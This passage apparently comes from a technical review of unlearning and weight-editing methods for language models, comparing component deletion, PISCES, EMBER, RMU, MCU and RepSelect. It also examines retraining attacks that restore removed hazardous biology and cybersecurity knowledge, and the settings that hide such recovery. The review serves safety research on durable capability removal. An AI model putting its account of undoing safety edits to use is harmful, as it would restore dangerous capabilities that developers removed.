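In another example, the model's top prediction after "The princess lost" was "her". Deleting one subcomponent from the last attention layer changed the top prediction to "his". A subcomponent earlier on the same path responds to female names and words about women, but also to unrelated text, some of it apparently scientific. Deleting that one would probably have side effects, so it matters which subcomponent on a path a developer deletes.

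### Erasing a memorized completion

Vigouroux and Sharkey did measure side effects. They applied targeted decomposition to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, excluding embeddings (the vectors that represent each input token). They targeted two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". The decomposition found 248 subcomponents, about five per matrix.

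They deleted each subcomponent separately and measured the KL divergence from the original model on both lines and on more than 100,000 tokens of general text that did not contain them. For the general text, they used the 99th percentile as a near-worst case. Many subcomponents mattered for both lines, and some of these also mattered for general text, such as those active at the start of every line. Others mattered for only one of the two completions and for almost nothing else.

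Deleting these specialized subcomponents completely suppressed either "np" or "pd", while the divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. For comparison, changing the probabilities of two words from 50% each to 57% and 43% produces a divergence of about 0.01. Few other deletions in the literature have such small side effects.

This precision comes from including text in training that the deletion should not affect, rather than from the subcomponents being rank-one. Vigouroux and Sharkey repeated the decomposition on the two lines alone, without general text or the catch-all component. The resulting subcomponents still reproduced both completions, but deleting any of them heavily disturbed general text.

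Vigouroux and Sharkey then tried to exchange the two completions. Suppose one subcomponent reads the value a₁ on the numpy line and writes a₁U₁, and another reads a₂ on the pandas line and writes a₂U₂. Replacing U₁ with (a₂/a₁)U₂ makes the numpy subcomponent write a₂U₂, as the pandas subcomponent originally did. They made this exchange in both directions for two pairs of subcomponents, one in an attention layer and one in a feed-forward layer.

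The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", even inside ordinary code. On most general text the divergence stayed below 0.1, including in places where the model predicts "np" or "pd" for other reasons. The experiment covered only these two pairs. A successful swap is stronger evidence than a successful deletion that the subcomponents do what they seem to do, because the decomposition is trained to withstand ablations but not swaps.

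The completions are an easy unlearning target, though. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that the completions are short, memorized sequences tied to specific tokens, and that removing knowledge about the world will probably take more work. They also did not fine-tune a model to forget the same completions, which might have worked just as cleanly on such a narrow target, or retrain the edited model to see whether "np" came back.

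### From two lines of code to a whole language

CSS is a broader target. Vigouroux and Sharkey first tested whether the subcomponents they had found for it were sufficient, by running the four-layer model with only those 1,638 subcomponents. On CSS, the divergence from the original model was about 0.6, so the probabilities of likely words fell, on a weighted average, to about 55% of their original values. On every other language they tested, the divergence was at least 2, which corresponds to 14% or less. The reduced model tended to repeat "the" on English text and "count" on Python.

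The subcomponents thus contain most of what the model uses for CSS, but not enough for it to handle anything else. The model also uses many of them on other text, so Vigouroux and Sharkey did not delete them all. They looked for subcomponents that were often active on CSS and rarely on general text, then inspected those by hand. One responds to numbers before a unit of measurement, and another responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python.

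Deleting such subcomponents one at a time disturbed the model's predictions on CSS and left other languages unchanged. But each covers only a small part of the skill, so removing CSS altogether would require deleting many of them together, and perhaps some of the shared ones as well. No one knows how much of the skill a developer could remove before the damage spread to other languages. The contrast with "np" and "pd" suggests that broader capabilities are harder to remove precisely, even with the same method of decomposition.

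### Edits in a model with eight billion parameters

The experiments so far used models far smaller than deployed ones. *Weights Read and Write Features* extends deletion to Qwen-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, but decomposes only one of its matrices for this test. The method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), pairs each rank-one component with one feature of the model's activations. A small encoder switches on a few features for each token, and the components paired with them must together reproduce the matrix's output. Training therefore does not need to run the rest of the model to measure how an ablation changes the final prediction.

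A separately trained sparse autoencoder measures the effect of a deletion. This network rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, and many of the features correspond to recognizable topics. For a chosen feature, the procedure finds the components with the largest estimated effect on it, deletes between 1 and 50 of them and runs the model on a million tokens. The score is the change in the chosen feature divided by the change in the other features. The table shows this score divided by the score for deleting the same number of random components, so 1 means no better than chance.

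| Model | ASPD, one target feature | ASPD, several target features | VPD, one target feature | VPD, several target features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.7 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Components chosen for their effect on a feature can be expected to affect it more than random ones do, but the scores for VPD show that this is not guaranteed. In absolute terms, the edits were less concentrated on the target than the ratios suggest. For a single feature in Qwen-3-8B, the score was 0.053, so the change in the target was about a twentieth of the change in the other features.

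ASPD also drops some of the requirements that were supposed to make deletion safe. None of its losses requires the components to add up to the original matrix or to withstand ablation in arbitrary combinations. ASPD leaves out VPD's losses because adding them to a related method generally made that method's results worse. ASPD also counts a component only on tokens where its feature is active, but subtracting the component from the weights changes the output on every token whose activations overlap with the direction the component reads.

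The experiment shows that concentrated edits are possible in a larger model, but it did not test whether they can remove a capability. It measured only the change in activation features at one matrix. Other layers could supply the same information, or the feature might have little effect on what the model writes.

### An emoticon edit compared with LoRA

Bushnaq and colleagues directly compared component editing with fine-tuning, but to change a behavior rather than remove it. They wanted their model to turn every emoticon into a surprised face, such as ":o". The edit had to depend on context, because a colon usually doesn't begin an emoticon. They found six subcomponents in one feed-forward matrix that were active on the first character of emoticons and nearly inactive elsewhere, and chose one to edit.

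Let that subcomponent be UVᵀ, and let û be the direction, scaled to length 1, that raises the probability of the letter "o". The edited matrix is

W′ = W − (U + αû)Vᵀ

The subtraction replaces the old subcomponent with −αûVᵀ. The sign is negative because the product of Vᵀ and the input is negative on emoticons. If that product is −2 and α is 3, the edited subcomponent outputs 6û. With α = 0, the edit would only delete the subcomponent.

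For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA additions to the same matrix on either 10 or 947 examples. Each example was a position where the subcomponent mattered, with the 20 tokens before it and the 20 after. The loss rewarded predicting "o" at that position and penalized divergence from the original model on the surrounding tokens. They varied the penalty for LoRA and α for the hand edit, then compared each edited model's side effects against the probability it gave to "o".

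| Fine-tuning | Side effects within 20 tokens, compared with the hand edit | Side effects on text in general, compared with the hand edit |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 10 examples | Fewer | Not fewer |
| LoRA, 947 examples | Fewer | Fewer |

The results for 10 examples resemble edit (c) on the toy matrix, which did the most harm on inputs outside its training data. With more examples, this weakness disappeared. On this task, component editing at best needed fewer labelled examples, while fine-tuning was more precise once it had enough of them. Even that advantage depends on having already computed a decomposition, which also helped LoRA by identifying the positions to train on.

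Some features of the design favoured the hand edit. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They also measured success only at positions where the edited subcomponent was active, so the edit could have missed emoticons handled mainly by the other five without lowering its score. But this was the first editing method they tried. A layer lies between the edited matrix and the output, and choosing an edit direction that disturbs this layer less might reduce the side effects. They also suggest training LoRA additions that can only read or write along the directions of chosen subcomponents.

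The comparison applies only partly to unlearning. Fine-tuning a model to rewrite an answer can train toward the exact new answer, but gradient-based unlearning often has only an answer to train away from. LoRA's advantage might therefore be smaller when the goal is removal. Plain deletion would also be a simpler edit than the one Bushnaq and colleagues made, since it would not have to add anything new.

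### A deletion that equals a training step

The contrast between deleting and training is less sharp than it appears. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, compute the part of a matrix to delete with a formula, from the inputs that the matrix receives:

W⁺ = W S⁺ (S⁺ + S⁻)⁻¹

S⁺ is the sum of xxᵀ over the inputs x from the forget set, and S⁻ is the same sum for the retain set. If S⁺ + S⁻ has no inverse, a standard substitute takes the inverse's place. The edited matrix is W − αW⁺. With α = 1, the edit removes the matrix's response to directions that occur only in the forget set and preserves its response to directions that occur only in the retain set. It weakens the response to shared directions in proportion to the forget set's share of the total. If that share is three quarters along a direction that does not mix with others, a quarter of the response remains.

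For the two-skill matrix, with vA as the forget set, vB as the retain set and α = 1, the formula gives exactly edit (c), the result of further training. Kwon and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, their deletion equals one step of a form of gradient descent that corrects for curvature, applied to a loss that shrinks the matrix's output on the forget set. "Deletion" here describes how they compute the edit, and the edited weights can be the same as those training would produce.

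They tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B using TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. They removed some of the facts and compared the results with those of several kinds of fine-tuning. In the table, lower is better for exact recall, and higher is better for the other two measures. The privacy score is 1 for a model trained without the removed facts.

| Method | Exact recall of removed text | Utility | Privacy score |
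|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion by formula | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| NPO | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| AltPO | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| SimNPO | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| RMU | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Gradient difference | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

The deletion suppressed exact recall most thoroughly, but the three best fine-tuning methods kept slightly more of the model's usefulness and came much closer to a model that had never seen the facts. Deletion clearly beat RMU on recall and usefulness, so it would have looked better in a study with RMU as the only fine-tuned baseline. Its main advantage was that it took about two minutes, while the gradient-based methods took tens of minutes and used roughly thirty times as much computation.

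The strength of the edit mattered too. The figures above come from a version that edits each matrix in proportion to how much of it W⁺ accounts for. When Kwon and colleagues removed one class from an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the edited model scored 0.930 for similarity to a retrained model with α = 1, compared with 0.952 for plain fine-tuning. Searching for the best α raised the score to 0.984. Their main experiments don't include a relearning test, which would be useful because skill A returned in a single step after edit (c).

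*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) also uses curvature to choose which components to delete. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values in some direction. Components with high curvature on average are shared by many texts, while those with low curvature may matter for only a few, such as memorized passages. Deleting the low-curvature components suppressed memorization better than a strong training-based method designed for that purpose. But abilities such as fact recall, arithmetic and logical reasoning depend on high- and low-curvature components to different degrees, so the deletion harms some more than others. The method also targets memorization in general rather than one chosen subject.

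### Removing whole concepts with PISCES

The most direct evidence for more precise removal comes from Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*. Their method, PISCES, uses sparse autoencoders to find directions for a concept such as golf or uranium in the output weights of feed-forward layers. The output of such a layer is

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

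where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is its list of outgoing weights. The output is a combination of these lists, so an autoencoder trained on the outputs can also be applied to the lists themselves. It expresses each vᵢ as a mixture of features, with a strength for each.

To find the features for a concept, PISCES computes which words each feature makes more or less likely. It keeps the features whose most affected words are mostly about the concept, and a person checks the selection. For each chosen feature, PISCES finds the feature's largest strength in any neuron, M, and selects the neurons where its strength is at least τM. It replaces the feature's strength in those neurons with −μM and rebuilds their outgoing weights. For example, if M = 5, τ = 0.5 and μ = 1, a strength of 4 is above the threshold of 2.5 and becomes −5.

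When μ is above zero, PISCES makes the neuron write in the direction opposite to the concept, whereas deletion would only set the strength to zero. PISCES leaves the incoming weights alone, so the neuron still responds to the same text. It edits only selected neurons because every rebuilt list contains a small error, and many such errors together harm the model.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed eleven concepts, one at a time, from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared PISCES with RMU, with ELM, which trains a LoRA addition, and with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which calculate weight changes for individual facts. To make the comparison fair, they tried 100 combinations of settings for each method on each concept. The scores below are percentages of the original model's performance. The last column gives accuracy on the concept after fine-tuning on text about it that excluded the answers to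 the test questions.

| Model and method | Concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
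| Llama, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |

On Gemma, PISCES was more precise than both fine-tuning methods. It removed as much as ELM with much less damage to knowledge of similar topics, and it removed more than RMU while preserving more of the MMLU score. On Llama, PISCES had no clear advantage over RMU, the best fine-tuning method there. The two differed by less than one point on each of the first three measures, well within the error margins.

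The difference after retraining was more consistent. On Llama, retraining raised accuracy from 8.3% to 93.2% of the original after RMU, and from 7.7% to 65.4% after PISCES. Retraining restored most of what PISCES had removed from Llama and a little under half of what it had removed from Gemma. PISCES therefore resisted retraining better than RMU or ELM, but its removal was far from permanent. MEMIT appeared equally resistant on Gemma, but it had cut the MMLU score almost in half, so the low accuracy after retraining may reflect general damage to the model.

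The results also depended on how well the autoencoder had isolated the concept. Gur-Arieh and colleagues judged whether each selected feature in Gemma matched the concept or something broader, such as sport instead of baseball. The better the features matched a concept, the lower the model's accuracy on it after the edit (a correlation of −0.72 across the eleven concepts). PISCES worked best for concepts such as golf and baseball and less well for uranium. Removing concepts that needed more features also tended to lower MMLU scores more. PISCES would therefore be poorly suited to removing a dangerous subject that lacks clean features of its own.

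### Whether the model still recognizes the answer

All the concept questions in that comparison were open-ended, so the model had to produce the answer itself. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026), which shares two authors with PISCES, tested removal with multiple-choice questions. It left PISCES out of its main results because PISCES targets output in open-ended generation and does poorly on multiple-choice tests. Some of PISCES's apparent success may therefore be suppression, and the model may still have the knowledge and be able to use it to pick the right option.

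They tested a related method in its place, SNMF, which finds directions for a concept in the activations of feed-forward layers and removes them from those layers' weights. They also introduced EMBER, which edits token embeddings. EMBER represents the embeddings of many tokens as sums of shared components, each used by only a few tokens, and selects the components that belong mainly to tokens found only in text about the concept. It then subtracts those components from the tokens' embeddings, sometimes subtracting more than the full component.

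The table gives accuracy, in percent, on multiple-choice questions about 18 concepts and about similar topics. Guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Gemma, concept | Gemma, similar topics | Llama, concept | Llama, similar topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 89.2 | 84.4 | 92.4 |
| SNMF | 43.7 | 69.9 | 43.8 | 75.1 |
| EMBER | 49.4 | 86.4 | 45.8 | 85.4 |
| SNMF and EMBER | 37.7 | 77.8 | 29.1 | 76.4 |
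| RMU | 43.4 | 72.4 | 22.8 | 78.0 |
| RMU and EMBER | 29.9 | 80.8 | 22.2 | 81.6 |

SNMF and RMU removed almost exactly the same amount from Gemma, so their precision can be compared fairly. RMU did slightly less damage to performance on similar topics. On Llama, RMU removed far more and still did less damage. Deleting directions from the feed-forward weights was thus no more precise than fine-tuning in either model. EMBER did much better on Gemma, where it removed somewhat less than RMU but lowered performance on similar topics by only 2.8 points, compared with 16.8 for RMU. In both models, combining RMU with EMBER removed more than EMBER alone and did less damage than RMU alone.

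Suslik and colleagues also ran a control in which they added random noise to the embeddings of the same tokens, in proportion to the size of EMBER's edits. Llama's accuracy on the concept fell only to 76.9%, compared with 45.8% after EMBER, so the direction of the edit mattered and not just the choice of tokens.

The remaining damage was concentrated in words closely tied to the concept. After SNMF and EMBER were used to remove Harry Potter from Gemma, the model could still identify Prince Harry. After the same methods were used to remove Valentine's Day from Llama, the model could describe the scent of a rose but got stuck in a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. Methods that leave the embeddings unchanged also produced incoherent answers more often for closely related words, so EMBER is not the only cause.

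After retraining on paragraphs about the concept, Llama's accuracy reached 70% with RMU but only 35% with SNMF and EMBER combined, about six points higher than before retraining. Adding EMBER to RMU lowered the accuracy after retraining from 70% to 47%. An attacker with the weights could also undo EMBER's edit on Gemma without any training. Gemma uses the same matrix to represent tokens at the input and to choose them at the output, and EMBER changes only the input copy, so the attacker could replace that copy with the intact output matrix.

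## Whether retraining brings the capability back

Retraining restored many of the harmful answers that Orgad and colleagues had removed by deleting weights, and part of the knowledge that PISCES had erased. How much returns depends on the edit, the text used for retraining, the length of the retraining and the questions asked afterwards. A poor choice of text, length or questions can make a removal look permanent when it is easily reversed.

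### Old knowledge or new teaching

*Distance Is Not Enough* compares retraining on forgotten facts, on retained facts and on mixtures of the two, using TOFU's facts about invented authors. If a forgotten fact returns after retraining on the retained facts alone, it must have survived the unlearning. If it returns after retraining on the forgotten facts themselves, the model may have learned it again.

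Later work follows Deeb and Roger in testing the model on forgotten facts left out of the retraining. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, 2026) retrain a model on 80% of the questions it was made to unlearn and test it on the other 20%. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (*RepSelect*, 2026) retrain a model on texts about 94 hazardous biology questions and test it on 95 others.

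A retraining test is informative only if the held-out facts can't be inferred from the facts used for retraining. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer "golf" for every athlete in one sport, such as basketball, then retrained them on the true sport of half the athletes. Every model then got the other half completely right, because the answer was the same for every athlete. With a set of unrelated general facts, however, no model regained more than 7% accuracy, so the test was of little use for comparing the methods.

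Another way to separate old knowledge from new is to retrain a reference model that never saw the forgotten facts, as *Distance Is Not Enough* does. It measures recall by extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word once it has the beginning. If the model needs the first six words of a ten-word answer, the score is 0.4. The table shows the scores of versions of Llama-3.2-1B after retraining on forgotten and retained facts together. NPO is a fine-tuning method that treats the forgotten answers as dispreferred, and forget-retain pruning (FRP) deletes individual weights.

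| Passes through the data | Reference | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

The RMU model had the lowest score before retraining and by far the highest after one pass. The reference model's score barely rose in that pass, so almost all of the RMU model's gain came from knowledge that RMU had not removed. The pruned model was the slowest to recover, but after ten passes it had regained far more than the reference model learned from scratch. Deleting weights therefore left much of the knowledge recoverable, and pruning resisted retraining only slightly better than NPO.

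### Settings that hide a recovery

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. The next table shows the same models after one pass at different learning rates, with each rate given relative to the one in the main experiments.

| Learning rate | Reference | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| Standard | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| Double | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
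| Five times | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 |
| Ten times | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |

RMU looks like the most robust of the three methods when models are retrained at half the standard learning rate, but it is clearly the least robust at the standard rate. At ten times the standard rate, all three look robust only because the retraining has damaged the models. The RMU model's utility, a combined score from 0 to 1 on retained material, fell from 0.581 to 0.445.

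The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, matters just as much. *Distance Is Not Enough* tried five optimizers at the highest of these learning rates. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) recovered nothing, and adding momentum hardly helped. Adafactor ruined every model, including the reference. Only Adagrad revealed a difference at that rate, raising the RMU model to 0.597 and the pruned one to 0.137. However, each optimizer ran at a single learning rate, and SGD usually needs a higher one than the others. The results show that an attack can fail because its optimizer and learning rate don't suit each other, but they don't show that SGD is harmless.

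The effect of these settings depends on the training data. The RMU model that reached 0.461 when retrained on the combined data stayed below 0.04 after one pass through either the forgotten or the retained facts alone. One pass through the forgotten facts is about 50 training steps, which may have been too few. But with the same attack settings, another RMU model in the same paper reached 0.420 when retrained on the forgotten facts alone and 0.291 on the retained facts alone. A single failed attack is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

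The length of retraining also came up in the comments on *Unlearning needs to be more selective progress report*, a LessWrong post. Roger, who co-wrote the study with Deeb, asked how much of the apparent robustness came from stopping the retraining too early. The reply promised retraining curves and a test with independent facts, run until recovery levelled off. Recent tests are longer. Xiao and colleagues retrain for 100 passes on the hazardous questions and report the highest accuracy reached, smoothed over ten passes, while Sondej and colleagues report the worst case over ten passes.

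### Pruned concepts in small models

An early study of deletion followed by retraining, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024), used much smaller models: DistilBERT (66 million parameters), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2. The researchers first fine-tuned each model for three epochs (passes through the data) on named-entity recognition, the task of labelling the people, places and organizations in news sentences.

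To remove the concept of location names, the researchers ranked the neurons by the difference between their average activation on these names and on other words. They then pruned the top-ranked half of the neurons and retrained the model on the original task. The table gives the F1 score for all types of names. F1 combines precision and recall, and is 1 for perfect labelling.

| Stage | DistilBERT, top half pruned | DistilGPT2, top half pruned | DistilGPT2, random half pruned |
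|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered almost completely after two epochs of retraining. Its score on location names alone fell from 0.959 to 0.049 after pruning, then rose to 0.941 after retraining. Pruning the neurons for people's names gave much the same result.

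In DistilBERT, the concept reappeared earlier in the network. Before pruning, the neurons most responsive to location names made up 22% of the sixth and last layer and 14% of the fourth. After retraining, they made up 9% of the remaining neurons in the last layer and 20% in the fourth. In GPT-2, they spread more evenly across the layers.

Neurons that came to represent the concept had often responded to something similar before. One in DistilBERT's fifth layer had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze", and after retraining it also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus". The ranking exaggerates the shift between layers because it only compares neurons with one another. When Lo and colleagues removed the top half, which was concentrated in the later layers, other neurons had to take the top places whether or not they had changed. The examples of individual neurons are better evidence that the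 concept moved.

The experiment is weaker evidence that deletion leaves a capability behind. The retraining data contained labelled locations, so the models could have learned the task again, which had taken only three epochs of fine-tuning the first time. A useful comparison would be to teach the same pruned network a task that DistilBERT had never learned. If the new task took much longer to learn, some trace of the old one had probably survived.

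Removing half of all neurons is also a crude way to delete one concept, and it didn't work in DistilGPT2. Pruning the chosen neurons in that model did less harm than pruning random ones, so they can't have been the ones the task most depended on. The study still shows that a network can reassign a function to neurons that survive a deletion. A developer who prunes a concept and then trains the model on anything related to it will probably need to check whether the concept has returned.

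### Fine-tuning along directions that retraining misses

Unlearning by fine-tuning did no better at first. Xiao and colleagues report that recovery rates exceeded 88% in Deeb and Roger's 2024 tests. One response was to move the weights further from their original values. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) linked resistance to tampering with the distance between the old and new weights, and proposed regularizing the weights during unlearning to increase that resistance. Methods from 2026 place more emphasis on the direction of the change.

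Xiao and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions in which Llama-3.1-8B's activations varied most on hazardous cybersecurity text. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Gradient ascent on the forget set mostly changed the activations along the dominant directions. Retraining then reversed those changes, often by more than 90%, but reversed much less of the change along the minor directions.

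They derive an approximate law for this. If σ² is the variance along a direction and T the number of retraining steps, then

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where c is a constant. Suppose retraining has reversed 90% of the change along one direction. Along another with a hundredth of the variance, it will have reversed about 2%, and it will need a hundred times as many steps to reach 90%. The derivation treats the network as linear close to its original weights, so it is a better guide to the order in which changes are reversed than to exact amounts.

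An example with two made-up facts shows how this can protect held-out knowledge. A model with weights w answers an input x with the number w · x. The facts have inputs x₁ = (1, 1, 0) and x₂ = (1, 0, 1), which share their first entry. With w = (1, 1, 1), the model gives the correct answer, 2, for both. The dominant direction of the two inputs is (2, 1, 1), and the minor one is (0, 1, −1). Subtracting two thirds of (2, 1, 1) from w changes both answers to 0. Subtracting twice (0, 1, −1) from the original w instead changes them to 0 and 4, which are also both wrong.

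Retraining on the first fact until its answer is 2 again adds (1, 1, 0) to w in both cases, which also raises the second answer by 1. After the dominant edit, the second answer goes from 0 to 1, halfway to the correct value of 2. After the minor edit, it goes from 4 to 5, further from the correct value. Correcting some answers after a dominant edit also corrects the rest, because the edit shifts many answers in the same way. A minor edit shifts them differently, so an attacker would need to correct each one.

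Xiao and colleagues turned this into a method called minor component unlearning (MCU). Before computing the loss, MCU removes the activations' components along the average activation and the few strongest directions, so the loss acts only on what is left. They combined MCU with RMU and with MLP Breaking, a loss that makes feed-forward layers' outputs perpendicular to their original outputs.

They also combined it with an older method from Sondej and Yang (2025), *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of terms, each the product of an incoming activation and a gradient at the matrix's output. CIR removes the most common directions from both the activations and the output gradients before changing the weights. A third technique, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), searches for weights that can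 change slightly without undoing the forgetting.

The table gives accuracy in percent on held-out questions for Llama-3.1-8B, where guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, retrained | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
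| MLP Breaking, MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 31.4 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement. MCU alone helps only a little, and on cybersecurity, adding SAM to CIR helps more than adding MCU. Models treated with the best combinations still score close to chance after 100 passes of retraining, and the three combinations that include CIR keep MMLU accuracy within about a point of the original 65.1%. Fine-tuning can thus make knowledge very hard to recover by retraining on related questions, with little loss of general ability as measured by MMLU.

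The controls support the idea that it matters which directions are subtracted. When Xiao and colleagues subtracted 32 random directions instead of the 32 strongest, cybersecurity accuracy after retraining was 37.6%, no better than with CIR alone. Subtracting directions of middling strength gave 36.9%. They also compared models that had forgotten equally well, with accuracy of about 24% before retraining. Retraining raised accuracy to 38.9% without MCU and 32.6% with it.

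In another test, the attacker retrained the unlearned model to match the original model's internal activations. MCU resisted this well, and accuracy on cybersecurity reached only 28.7%. The result is evidence about what remains in the weights, but an attacker who already had the original model would have no reason to repair the unlearned one.

### RepSelect

Sondej and colleagues built on CIR to make RepSelect. It first trains a temporary LoRA addition on the forget set, so that the model openly shows the unwanted behaviour. Then it collects the gradients for each feed-forward matrix over the whole forget set and finds their strongest directions by singular value decomposition, which also gives each direction a strength λ. By default it takes the 512 strongest and scales the part of the update along each one by

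λ_min / λ

where λ_min is the smallest strength among them. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps a tenth of its size, and directions outside the 512 are unaffected. RepSelect applies this to both sides of the matrix, makes a single change to the weights and discards the LoRA addition.

The reasoning behind RepSelect is similar to that behind MCU. Sondej and colleagues simulated an attack and compared its changes to the weights with those made by unlearning methods. Of the change within the strong directions they analysed, the 50 strongest accounted for 34% for the attacker, between 33% and 41% for the older unlearning methods, and only about 6% for RepSelect. The older methods had therefore made their changes largely in directions where an attacker would reverse them.

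The main experiments cover three models and five targets: hazardous biology, hazardous cybersecurity, facts about real people, advice on abusing animals, and sycophancy. Sondej and colleagues stopped every method once its KL divergence on Wikipedia text exceeded 0.01, a strict limit on collateral damage. They then retrained the models and measured the average probability the models gave to tokens in the unwanted answers. In all 15 combinations of model and target, RepSelect reduced this probability by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five older fine-tuning methods, with a median of 10.

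For biology in Llama-3.1-8B, NPO and RMU had hardly lowered the probability when they reached the damage limit, so retraining had little to undo. That comparison shows that RepSelect is more precise, but it is weaker evidence about whether the other methods' forgetting would last. Animal abuse is the better test of durability, because the older methods produced about as much forgetting as RepSelect, and retraining then reversed nearly all of theirs.

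RepSelect's results also vary with the target. In Llama-3.1-8B, retraining raised the average probability from 0.017 to 0.033 for biology and from 0.128 to 0.178 for animal abuse. Sondej and colleagues report that the animal abuse probability was still 13% lower per token after retraining than it was originally. They point out that over 50 tokens this compounds to about 0.1% of the original probability. But that figure is for one exact wording, and the model could still give equally harmful advice in other words.

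An attacker who knows about RepSelect might aim the retraining at the weak directions it uses. When Sondej and colleagues tried this, the attack recovered less of the capability than ordinary retraining in all four cases, for instance 0.023 compared with 0.033 for biology in Llama. Those directions carry little of what the retraining texts have in common, so an attack restricted to them probably loses most of its signal.

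### Pruning and fine-tuning under the same attack

*Distance Is Not Enough* provides the most direct comparison of deletion with fine-tuning. It includes the selective pruning of Pochinkov and Schoots, which deletes whole neurons, and its own FRP. For a weight w, let f be the typical size of the incoming activation on the forget set and r its size on the retain set. FRP computes

F = |w| · f / r and R = |w| · r / f

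with a small constant to avoid division by zero. It ranks the weights that feed each output by F, takes off a penalty for a high rank by R, adds a bonus for size, and deletes the top few percent.

A deletion should survive retraining on ordinary text if the deleted weights receive near-zero activations on that text. The gradient for a weight is proportional to its incoming activation, so this retraining can barely change those weights. An attacker who has the forgotten material can use it to reactivate those inputs, which weakens the protection.

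The table gives extraction strength before and after one pass of retraining on the forgotten and retained facts together, and utility before retraining. The figures are averages over forget sets of three sizes.

| Method | 1B, before | 1B, after | 1B, utility | 3B, before | 3B, after | 3B, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.082 | 0.658 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.441 | 0.498 | 0.195 | 0.553 | 0.584 |
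| NPO | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.487 | 0.082 | 0.281 | 0.663 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.561 | 0.054 | 0.755 | 0.664 |
| Selective pruning | 0.124 | 0.237 | 0.486 | 0.187 | 0.443 | 0.589 |
| FRP with retain penalty | 0.099 | 0.201 | 0.494 | 0.093 | 0.195 | 0.555 |
| FRP without penalty | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.384 | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.499 |

In the smaller model, gradient difference, NPO and selective pruning happened to start with almost equal forgetting and utility. After the attack, selective pruning had the lowest score of the three. This is good evidence for deletion, since neither weaker forgetting nor greater damage can explain the difference.

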